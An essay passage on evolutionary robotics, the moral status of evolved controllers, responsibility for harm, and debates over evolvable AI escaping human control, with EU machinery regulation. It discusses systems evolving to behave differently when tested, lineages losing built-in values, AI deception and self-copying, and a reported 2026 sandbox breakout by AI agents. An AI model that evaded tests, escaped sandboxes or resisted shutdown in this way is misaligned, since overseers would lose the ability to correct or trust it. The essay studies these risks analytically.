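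Suppose one controller exploits a quirk of the simulation, scoring 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it isn't, while another ignores the quirk and always scores 80. Selection favours the first controller if the quirk is present in every trial, but favours the second if it is present in only half of them, because the first then averages 60.

The variation has to be between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues added extra noise that was equally strong in every trial. Controllers evolved that used the noise, and they failed badly on the real robot, where the noise was weaker.

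Jakobi first tested the method on a Khepera, using the junction task, in which a robot has to remember which side a lamp was on. His simulation didn't contain a junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of one corridor, the program moved it into a second corridor at right angles. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. He also varied other features of the simulation from trial to trial.

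| Feature | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead |

Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, against an estimated 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one network on the Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest corridor lay outside the range used in the simulation. (Sixty successes in a row don't prove perfection. A robot that failed 5% of the time would still manage them about once in 22 attempts.)

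His second test used the Sussex triangle robot. Earlier controllers evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely when the researchers switched on flashing lamps. In Jakobi's simulation, a pixel aimed at a white shape always returned a brightness of 14 or 15, and one aimed at the dark wall returned a value between 0 and 13. The way the values varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulation reached the triangle instead of a square in 195 of 200 trials. In one of the five failures, Jakobi was blocking the light while he polished the rails. In three others, the robot spun past the triangle and ran out of time. In the last, the robot drove into a wall, and he couldn't explain why.

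Jakobi could predict that both networks would do their task in the real world because they had done it reliably in simulations that had little else in common. He didn't need to know how either network worked, but understanding the mechanism would allow broader predictions. He could predict only that the robot would probably succeed under a certain range of conditions, not what it would do outside them.

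The method also fails to produce a reliable controller when there is too much variation. Jakobi first tried the triangle task with the type of network that had worked on the real robot, but repeated runs failed until he changed the design.

It also protects only against the dependencies that the experimenter thinks to break, because the controller can still use whatever stays the same in every trial. Floreano and Mondada could have moved the lamp away from the charger at random during evolution, and no successful robot would have relied on the light. But the light was also the robot's only means of finding the charger from a distance, so the evolved robots might not have been able to find it at all.

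## Moral status of evolved controllers and responsibility for what they do

Floreano and Mondada ran 8,000 trials in the corridor experiment and discarded nearly every network they tested. Nobody seriously thinks this wronged the networks, each of which was a list of about twenty numbers. It is harder to say what would make discarding a controller wrong, or who would be to blame if a more capable robot of the same kind injured someone.

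An entity has moral status if there are ethical limits on how people may treat it. Someone who smashes a neighbour's piano wrongs the neighbour, but someone who tortures the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. Many philosophers attribute this difference to sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure.

### Reproduction and evolution as grounds for moral status

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, offer two other grounds for moral status. They discuss physical robots whose bodies evolve along with their controllers, with 3D printers and robot arms assembling each new generation. The first ground is that these robots reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues call the crucial difference between life and non-life in biology. The second is that they are products of evolution as well as human design. If people came to see the robots as a form of life, they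 might feel obligations to them like those they feel towards whales, dolphins, dogs and cats, and might ask whether shutting down a population amounted to killing.

The four animals in the comparison are all sentient, which probably explains the obligations to them better than their ability to reproduce does. Bacteria reproduce, and people kill them by the million when they clean a kitchen. It is wrong to beat a mule, even though mules generally can't reproduce.

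An evolutionary origin is not a convincing reason by itself to grant a controller moral status either. Funes's Lego structures also came from variation and selection, and nobody has moral obligations to them. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, notes that some engineers imitate mutation and selection when they design machines, and finds it implausible that a machine gains moral status this way. He also thinks that a genetically enhanced baby would have the same status as any other child, so a designed origin doesn't take moral status away.

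Eiben and colleagues could reply that they are comparing whole robot populations to species, and that people protect rare orchids even though orchids presumably feel nothing. But extinction is bad largely because it is permanent, and someone could rebuild a robot lineage from saved files. The comparison is therefore a reason to keep the files, but not to keep the robots running.

Evolution might still be evidence that a robot feels, since natural selection produced animals that feel, and selection for similar abilities might produce robots that feel. But nobody knows what feeling contributes to fitness. Flanagan and Polger's *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* defends the view that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, even if people do it consciously. If that view is right, selecting robots for their abilities does not guarantee that they will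 feel anything.

### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Danaher holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with recognised moral status, people should give it the same status, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He accepts that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so people already infer them from behaviour. To be consistent, anyone who treats yelping and flinching as evidence of pain in a dog must treat them as evidence of pain in a robot. On this view, a robot that behaved like an animal in pain would have the same moral status as the animal, and it might be wrong to damage it, erase its memories or switch it off without a good reason.

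Danaher asks for most of the relevant cues in similar circumstances, and the corridor robot shows only one. It turns away from walls, much as an animal recoils from something that hurts. An injured dog also limps, guards the wound and may avoid the place where it got hurt. The robot does none of this, and it can't learn from a collision because its weights are fixed.

Ethical behaviourism is much less helpful for judging a machine whose behaviour resembles no animal's. Danaher claims that matching behaviour is sufficient for moral status, not that it is necessary, so a robot without it could still have moral status. He also rejects theories that allow a being to be sentient without any outward sign, because nobody could apply them. But an evolved robot might show signs that nobody recognises. For example, if distress made it drive in circles, people would probably think it had a mechanical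 fault.

Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, so recordings from an evolved network would count as evidence. But he points out that neuroscientists learn which brain patterns accompany pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel. An evolved controller can't answer that question, so there are no reports of feeling to match with its recordings.

Knowledge of the mechanism could also count against a match. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, the two-photocell vehicle gives no reason to believe it feels a desire for light, because its wiring fully explains why it chases a lamp. This standard needs some care, since a complete account of a dog's neurons might also leave out its feelings.

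### Bryson's duty not to build

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. By "slaves" she means servants that people own. She says a robot's memory should be continuously backed up and its body mass-produced, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, adds that people can stay agnostic about whether machines have experiences, because they can avoid building motivation systems that involve suffering.

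On this view, whether a robot behaves like us does not matter, because the duty applies before the robot exists. But builders can leave suffering out only if they know what they are building into the robot. Bryson says that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or through the way it acquires its intelligence. That indirect control can be loose in an evolutionary run. In Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world, for example, the designers cared only about eating, but the best reward function penalised thirst.

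A penalty isn't necessarily suffering. Adding 0.05 to all four rewards in that world makes them all zero or positive, but a perfect planner with a fixed lifespan would still choose the same actions. An engineer therefore can't tell from a minus sign whether a controller feels pain, and removing negative numbers from the controller wouldn't accomplish what Bryson asks.

Bryson says the misery of being dominated may be unavoidable in evolved intelligence, by which she means animals, but engineers can safely leave it out of designed artefacts. An evolved robot is an artefact whose motivations come from selection, so it isn't clear which category it belongs in. It may also fail her test of being replaceable. A controller stored as a file is easy to copy, but a circuit like Thompson's, which exploits the physical quirks of its hardware, might not work on another chip.

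Danaher and Bryson partly answer different questions, since whether to create a machine that suffers is separate from how to treat one that already exists. Someone could accept both a duty not to build such machines and a duty to treat existing ones well, because neither duty settles the other question.

### Signs of feeling in unfamiliar minds

The usual signs of feeling can mislead even in familiar cases. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can hardly move, while a doll that cries when tipped over feels nothing. A sign is evidence of feeling to the extent that it is more likely to appear with feeling than without it.

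Suppose we start with a 1% probability that a system can feel pain, and then look for a recognisable sign of pain. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| System | Sign appears if it feels pain | Sign appears if it doesn't | Probability of pain if we see the sign | Probability of pain if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to a known animal | 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
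| Trained on human text | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolved without human data | 10% | 1% | 9% | 0.9% |

The second row illustrates a point the philosopher Jonathan Birch has made about language models. They learn from text in which people describe their pain, so they can reproduce the descriptions whether or not they feel anything, and the sign is not evidence either way. In the third row, the sign is still some evidence of pain because the controller had nobody to copy. But its absence barely changes the estimate, since an unfamiliar mind might express pain in some other way.

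In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed examining a system's internal workings to assess whether it might be conscious, and a revised version followed in 2025. They list the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as feedback in perceptual processing and a "global workspace" that makes selected information available throughout the system. The method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

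Small evolved networks are convenient subjects for this because researchers can inspect every connection, but the results would be hard to interpret. The corridor robot's two motor units have feedback, for example, but a feature that is meaningful in a human brain may mean almost nothing in a network that small. The lists also come from theories developed largely to explain human consciousness, and an evolved system might feel through a mechanism that none of those theories describes.

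Controllers that evolve without human data don't copy human signs of feeling, but selection can still produce such signs for reasons unrelated to feeling. The corridor robot, for example, recoils from walls because recoiling raised its ancestors' scores. If a laboratory deleted every controller that showed signs of suffering, it would also favour any that suffered without showing it, just as Ofria's system favoured organisms that copied themselves quickly only outside the test. Evolved systems built around a language model, such as the coding agents of Zhang and colleagues, still have the problem of copied signs.

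### Whether the question makes sense

Harvey (2012), in *No Hard Feelings*, returns to the subject of his chapter *Evolving Robot Consciousness* (2002) and argues that the puzzle about robot feelings is a confusion of language. He says there are countless kinds of awareness for which someone could devise a test. A smoke alarm is aware of smoke but not of time, an alarm clock is aware of time but not of smoke, and a buyer can return either if it doesn't work. Experimenters can evolve this kind of awareness because they can score it. They have no test for what it is like to enjoy a red sunset, so Harvey thinks it meaningless to try to build that experience into a robot, or even to discuss whether a robot, a horse or a dog has it.

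Harvey is right that nobody can write a fitness function for feeling, but this doesn't show that evolved robots can't feel. Selection often produces traits that the fitness function doesn't mention, such as the corridor robot's habit of driving with six sensors in front. And if it is meaningless to ask whether a dog feels pain, as Harvey's view implies, the usual reason for not hurting it disappears. A commenter on the talk draws on the philosopher John Searle to argue that an experience may exist only for the one who has it and still be something that others can investigate objectively. Dentists, for example, investigate a patient's pain when they look for the cause of a toothache.

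### The individuals that evolution discards

If some evolved controllers could suffer, evolving them would add to the suffering, because evolution produces many failed controllers for each successful one. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He was concerned with artificial suffering in general, but his concern applies especially to evolutionary search.

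Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that networks like the corridor robot's can suffer. The networks are so alike that either nearly all of them can or none can, so there was a one-in-a-million risk that 8,000 trials in the run involved suffering. The expected number of such trials is 0.008, which seems small enough to ignore. For ten billion trials with the same kind of network, the expected number would be 10,000, even though the chance that any single network can suffer is still one in a million.

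The harm, if there is any, would come from running the controllers rather than from deleting them. A network that suffers during its trial is no better off if the program then copies it, and erasing a list of numbers that nobody is running hurts nobody. Running fewer or shorter trials would therefore help, but archiving every discarded genotype would not. This is very speculative for a controller of twenty numbers. It would matter more for large systems with inherited motives and the ability to learn, where putting the chance of suffering at one in a million might be far too confident.

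### Designing a process that designs the robot

Responsibility for harm is a more immediate problem than moral status, because a robot can hurt someone without feeling anything. Eiben and colleagues say that evolution makes the engineer's job "second order" design. People design an evolutionary system that builds the robot instead of designing the robot for a task themselves, so they have less influence on the result.

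We usually hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that manufacturers of learning machines can't predict what those machines will do and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. He called this a responsibility gap. Eiben and colleagues use the term for cases in which someone should take responsibility for a serious risk but it isn't obvious who. They add that responsibility includes taking precautions beforehand as well as accepting blame afterwards.

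Bryson argues that unpredictability doesn't excuse designers, who have to look for the unexpected effects of complex systems and account for them. She says courts take the same view. People whose dog kills a child, for example, may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder.

Matthias's argument also confuses predicting which robot will be dangerous with predicting that at least one will be. Suppose that one new robot in 1,000 has a dangerous habit and that a factory builds 20 robots a day. After 100 days, the chance that it has built at least one dangerous robot is about 86%. The engineers could have known that there would probably be one, even if they couldn't have said which.

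Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a "track and trace" account of what it means to control a system that nobody is steering. As Eiben and colleagues summarise it, the system must track human interests by behaving in line with what people value. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both how the process works and its moral and social significance. Eiben and colleagues add that, ideally, people should be able to monitor the process while it runs.

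### A robot that cuts tyres

Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that cut up car tyres because their task rewards them for collecting rubber. In a more specific version, a company evolves robots to clear scrap rubber from a disused tip and scores them by the weight they deliver each day. Staff test every new robot in a fenced yard that contains only scrap. In the thirtieth generation, one robot starts slicing strips off old tyres, scores well and leaves many offspring. One of these wanders into the visitors' car park and cuts halfway through a car's tyre. The tyre later bursts on the motorway, injuring the driver.

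Tracking fails because a kilogram of rubber from a parked car earned the same score as a kilogram from the tip. Selection therefore reflected the company's interest in rubber but not the driver's interest in sound tyres. The yard test couldn't reveal the problem because the yard contained no cars.

Tracing requires a person who understood the process and its significance. The company can use its records of every robot's genotype and ancestry to find the mutation that introduced cutting and list the robots that inherited it, but this only establishes where the behaviour came from. Suppose the engineer knew that the search would exploit any source of rubber but had never visited the site, while the site manager knew about the car park but thought that the robots only picked things up. Together they knew enough to prevent the accident, but neither knew enough alone, so tracing fails too.

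Eiben and colleagues regard tracing as the weaker condition for robot evolution generally, because nobody yet adequately understands how such a process unfolds. That may set the standard too high for this case. Someone only had to compare the scoring formula with a map of the site, not foresee the slicing or understand the network behind it. If the engineer had made that comparison and gone ahead anyway, tracking would still have failed, but it would be clear whom to blame.

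Even when the knowledge is divided, the gap mainly concerns individual blame. The company owned the robots, approved the score and could have made the two employees talk, so there is a good case for making it compensate the driver. Bryson would treat the robot like any other tool, with the operator normally responsible, or the manufacturer if it is at fault. She helped write the principles of robotics that a British research council adopted in 2011, under which it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

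Blaming the robot would achieve nothing. Bryson calls an action moral only if the agent could have done something else, society considers one of the options better, and the agent can recognise that option and act on this knowledge. The tyre-cutter could not tell scrap from someone's property.

### Robots that people grow fond of

Human control also depends on people being willing to use it. Eiben and colleagues worry that robots could evolve features that people find endearing, such as big eyes, a certain way of moving, or "lovely" sounds. A person might then give such a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or hesitate to switch it off.

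A robot doesn't have to do much to win people's sympathy. In the 1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all, and was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, without prompting, that it would be unethical to unplug it. A small bias would also be enough to spread an appealing feature. If 1% of a population has the feature, and human kindness gives those robots 10% more offspring than the others, about 54% will have it after 50 generations. The robots don't need to want affection, just as the predators that backed against a white wall didn't need to know that they were hard to see.

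A whimper that evolved in this way would be poor evidence of pain, because it would spread whether or not the robots felt anything. Danaher proposes guarding against faked pain by checking whether the behaviour is consistent. Keepers could record the robots when nobody is around, and whimpering that stopped whenever people left would look suspicious. But if they used the check to decide which robots to keep, they would select for robots that whimper all the time.

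Under the British principles, designers shouldn't give robots a deceptive appearance that exploits vulnerable users. In this case the whimper spread through the keepers' choices of which robots to keep, not through a designer's decision. The keepers could remove the whimper's advantage by choosing from performance records, without seeing or hearing the robots.

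## Rules for machines that evolve

Rules for evolving machines often have to regulate selection rather than individual robots, because a robot that behaves acceptably may have offspring that don't. Keepers regulate selection when they use only performance records to choose which robots will breed.

### Three risks and three measures

Eiben and colleagues name three risks of letting physical robots evolve. Multiplication is the risk that robots breed too fast and use up space, energy or raw materials, even if no single robot is dangerous. Maladaptation is the risk that selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it, as in the tyre-cutting example. Domination is the risk that robots become so much cleverer, stronger or steadier than people that they come to arrange people's lives. They might do this kindly, but people would still lose some of their freedom. Eiben and colleagues think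 animal-level intelligence could be enough for significant harm, because the robots have bodies and might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

They suggest controlling reproduction centrally, predicting where evolution is heading, and building values into the robots.

Under central control, robots couldn't breed in the wild. A reproduction centre would build every new robot, and its staff could limit daily production, test newborns before release and shut the process down. The limit on numbers is the strongest part of this measure because it works whatever the robots' goals are. If ten robots and all their copies each built one copy a week, there would be 10,240 robots after ten weeks. A centre limited to five a day would add 350 in that time. A lineage could escape the limit only by finding another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues consider very unlikely. As a precaution, they suggest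 making the robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control.

The centre's tests deserve less trust. Ofria also tested every mutant before letting it reproduce, and his organisms evolved to behave differently during the test. Eiben and colleagues point out that staff could inspect a new genotype before building the robot, and destroy the genotype if it failed a safety check. That would catch known faults, but people can read a controller completely and still not understand it, as Marstaller and colleagues found with the eight rules of their Markov Brain.

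Prediction is harder still. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model how robots would evolve in the real world, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Selection experiments give some support for forecasts about whole populations. For example, Hamilton's rule correctly predicted when simulated foragers would evolve altruism, without anyone needing to know how their networks worked. Specific tricks look much harder to forecast, since Sims didn't even foresee that tall creatures would fall over.

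A forecast also becomes less reliable if the keepers use it to decide which robots to build. They would then be selecting for robots that look safe in the forecasting simulation, including any that exploit its faults, as Feldt's braking programs did. Varying the simulation at random, as Jakobi did, would make its faults harder to exploit. The forecasters would also need good data, and a lineage might evolve to stop sharing its data. Eiben and colleagues propose a compulsory recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft.

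### Why a value needs checking in every generation

Designers might build in a value such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre, but mutation can change the value itself or how much it affects behaviour. In the simulation by Burtsev and colleagues, for example, the hunger formula was fixed, but its influence on behaviour evolved. Making a value immutable therefore isn't enough if the rest of the controller can evolve to stop responding to it.

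Behaviour can also hide the loss of a value, as in the shielding Ackley and Littman reported. A robot might stay near the centre out of habit long after its lineage had lost any aversion to breeding elsewhere. Eiben and colleagues therefore want thorough screening of every newborn robot and new technology that combines fixed values with adaptable features.

A rough model shows how much the screening matters. Suppose that mutation destroys the value in 1% of births and offspring inherit the loss. The table gives the share of robots without the value after 50 generations. In the last column, robots without it also leave 10% more offspring.

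| Screening | No advantage in losing the value | 10% more offspring without it |
|---|---|---|
| First generation only | 39% | 95% |
| Every newborn, missing a random tenth of faulty robots each time | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Every newborn, always missing the same tenth of faults | 6% | 64% |

The second row looks reassuring because a faulty lineage has to pass by chance in every generation. In the third row, the test can't detect the fault, so the robot and all its descendants pass. Repeating the same test doesn't help, so the screeners would have to keep changing it. Eiben and colleagues compare this to an arms race in which the controls must stay ahead of the robots' ways of escaping.

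### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised similar worries about AI in general in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. People set the criterion for success and control reproduction in their "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios an open environment selects and human control weakens.

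The corridor experiment was a breeder scenario. The best-known digital ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how Tierra's programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, though Ray set no score. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. Hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites followed. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

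Parasites would spread because they have less to copy. Suppose a complete program has 80 instructions, half of which do the copying. A parasite without that half has 40 instructions to copy, so it can produce two offspring while a host produces one. It can do this only while hosts are nearby, so parasites lose their advantage if they crowd the hosts out. Parasites don't want to exploit their neighbours. "Selfish" describes the kind of program that spreads, whether or not it has any goal.

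Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding may become unsafe if the breeders select for intelligence. People have bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a figure in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* shows this gradually eroding human control. The same account uses the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects, as an example of how an organism can manipulate another without superior intelligence.

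Their other main argument is that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose, and each attempt to delete them removes 99% of ordinary copies. A hundred of the million have a trait that lets half of them survive each attempt. These copies make up 0.5% of the survivors after one attempt, 20% after two and about 93% after three.

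But only about 14 copies are left by then, so an imperfect method might still eliminate them. The result depends on how fast the programs reproduce. If every survivor becomes ten before the next attempt, ordinary copies still fall by 90% each time, while evaders increase fivefold. Müller and colleagues conclude that humans must have absolute and complete control over reproduction. That goes further than Eiben and colleagues, who expect to keep adjusting imperfect controls.

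AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements instead of relying on chance mutations. Szathmáry is known for a theory of "major transitions", rare events in which life fundamentally reorganises itself. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another. They acknowledge that current self-improving systems remain in sandboxes (closed test environments) and that people still maintain them.

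### The argument that AI is domesticated

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection and will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher, and Simon Friederich disagreed in *The Selfish Machine*. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), their paper argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that agents with foresight direct it, and that AI resembles a domesticated animal because it evolves through the choices of people who want docile, obedient products. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, reproducing without human supervision. Boudry continued the dispute in a reply published in PNAS in July.

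They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses the same standard and concludes that house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of evolving coding agents, as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry argues against the paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answering that people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had offspring. He also rejects the claim that selection for ability erodes control. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

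Müller and colleagues also objected that nobody has central control over AI models that anyone can download and modify. For example, some users will select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one. Medieval farmers also developed crops without a central plan, and varied preferences make it less likely that all lineages will become selfish in the same way. A criminal who breeds a harmful program is dangerous, but the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

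In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their position by arguing that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by what they do, as a breeder judges an animal, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that deception, whether evolved or learned in training, can give AI leverage over people, which could help it start reproducing. They cite recent reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this copying didn't result from evolution, but say that it could open the way to an ecosystem. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

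Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. He objects that precaution can do harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though the disease carried a greater risk of clots. He also thinks the whole debate confuses two meanings of "goal": the persistent drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

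### What the robot experiments add to the debate

The battery-charging robot fits neither category in Boudry's distinction. It evolved, but it pursued something narrow that depended on its battery level, and it showed no sign of having a self to preserve. This supports his view that a few hundred generations of selection need not produce anything like an animal's drives. But the robot evolved to keep itself running under a fitness function that people wrote, so self-maintaining behaviour can appear under domestication whenever staying active raises the score. Boudry might reply, correctly, that this isn't a desire for self-preservation, but a robot that acts to keep its battery charged could cause trouble without such a desire.

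Ofria's organisms raise a similar difficulty for the comparison with dogs. He controlled their reproduction completely, so they were domesticated by Boudry's standard, yet they evolved to evade Ofria's test. Breeders who rely on behaviour may therefore lose control over a trait while still controlling reproduction. Müller and colleagues are right about that, but Ofria's example shows only that organisms can evolve to evade a particular test, not that greater intelligence leads to escape.

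The chess example is evidence against the idea that ability brings a drive to dominate. The claim that matters most here is that an ability can make escape easier without producing any wish to escape, and selection can then favour the variants that happen to use it that way. Chess ability cannot help a program escape because it is of no use outside the game, but the ability to write code and operate other computers could.

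None of these experiments took place in the open, so they provide little evidence about what would happen after an escape. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Müller and colleagues point to cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. Cyanobacteria caused this harm as a by-product of their success rather than by defeating a rival, so past arms races may be a poor guide to that kind of harm.

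A commenter on Boudry's second essay cites the July 2026 incident in which agents based on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the company Hugging Face, and considers the agents' use of many short-lived sandboxes a replication strategy. Such an escape removes one barrier to a feral population, but the agents would evolve only if their copies passed on differences that affected how many copies each one left.

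Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, says that they have sometimes frustrated people by thriving outside human control. The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents and thinks someone will probably release them at some point. They disagree mostly about how soon that will happen and how bad it would be.

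### Five properties to assess

To regulate breeding and ecosystems differently, regulators need to recognise when one becomes the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of the whole system, including the software around a model. The table applies these properties to three systems already described.

| Property | Corridor experiment | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
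|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new copies | A workstation copies the controllers | The system creates new agents from old ones | Programs copy themselves |
| Features that persist and pass to later versions | Connection weights | The agent's code | The program's code |
| A source of variation | Crossover and mutation | An agent proposes changes to its own code | Mutation |
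| Selection pressure | The navigation score | Benchmark scores | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Access to an environment | One corridor | Coding tools in a sandbox | Only the simulated computer |

All three systems have a complete evolutionary loop, and none is dangerous to the public. A checklist that recorded only whether each property was present would class a 70-gram robot with a program that could rent its own servers. The most important factors are how far the system can copy itself without permission and what it can reach.

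Rana and Singh link release to specific limits. A system should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developers should be able to revoke any variant. They also call for independent logs of risky actions and for shutdown tests under changed conditions. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model changes.

As with the tyre-cutting robots, such records would help an investigator after an accident but do less to prevent one. The shutdown tests come closest to examining a system's goals, because they show whether it still accepts shutdown when circumstances change.

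### European rules on self-evolving machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers some machines that change their own behaviour. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need independent third-party assessment. Two involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

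The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". On an ordinary reading, the term applies to a machine whose behaviour can keep changing, so it would not cover a controller that evolved in a laboratory and stayed fixed after sale, as the corridor robot's did. It is also unclear whether evolutionary search counts as a "machine learning approach". The regulation defines a safety function more clearly, as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

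That definition is harder to apply to an evolved network than to a conventional machine with a separate emergency stop. In the corridor robot, the same twenty or so numbers controlled both driving and avoiding walls, so any change to the driving could also change the avoidance. A manufacturer couldn't let the driving evolve and keep the avoidance fixed without adding a separate safety system.

Annex III of the regulation, as adopted in 2023, sets the safety requirements for design. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it would not cover most of the robots in these experiments. A company that built evolving robots for its own use at a mine would count as their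 manufacturer.

Reproduction would create a further problem for that company. The annexes listed by EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, include one procedure for approving a type of product and another for verifying single units. Type approval makes sense when thousands of machines share a design. If a reproduction centre built 20 robots a day, each with a different body and controller, they might need 20 separate verifications. That would be expensive, though Eiben and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to screen every newborn robot.

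### What changed in 2026

Machines containing AI could also fall under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. Their manufacturers then faced two sets of obligations for the same safety component, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now become part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, and that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

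Standards for these requirements will take time to write. In May, before the law was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that manufacturers could meanwhile rely on standards developed for the AI Act.

The AI Act remains relevant to high-risk AI outside machinery, and it treats learning more explicitly. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but a change to a learning system or its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

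The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance don't have one. The purpose the provider intends can differ both from what selection favoured and from what the controller pursues.

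### A robot that changes its gait

Suppose a company sells a six-legged robot that inspects factory pipes. When a leg breaks, the robot varies its gait until it can walk again. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on what the European Union counts as a "substantial modification" of a machine.

The definition covers physical and digital changes after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must make further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

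| What happens after the leg breaks | Foreseen or planned? | New risk that calls for such protection? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot selects a gait that the manufacturer has tested | Yes | No | No |
| It finds a new gait within tested limits on speed, force and movement | Probably | No | No |
| It finds a lurching gait and could topple onto someone unless staff add a stabiliser | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the gait counts as unforeseen |
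| The owner installs different search software, which finds a harmless gait | No | No | No |

The third case is difficult because the manufacturer planned the search but not its result. Cully and colleagues, for example, ran a search that produced a robot that walked on its elbows, without planning that gait. If planning the search were enough, every gait it found would count as planned, however dangerous, but requiring the manufacturer to foresee each gait would make an open-ended search almost useless.

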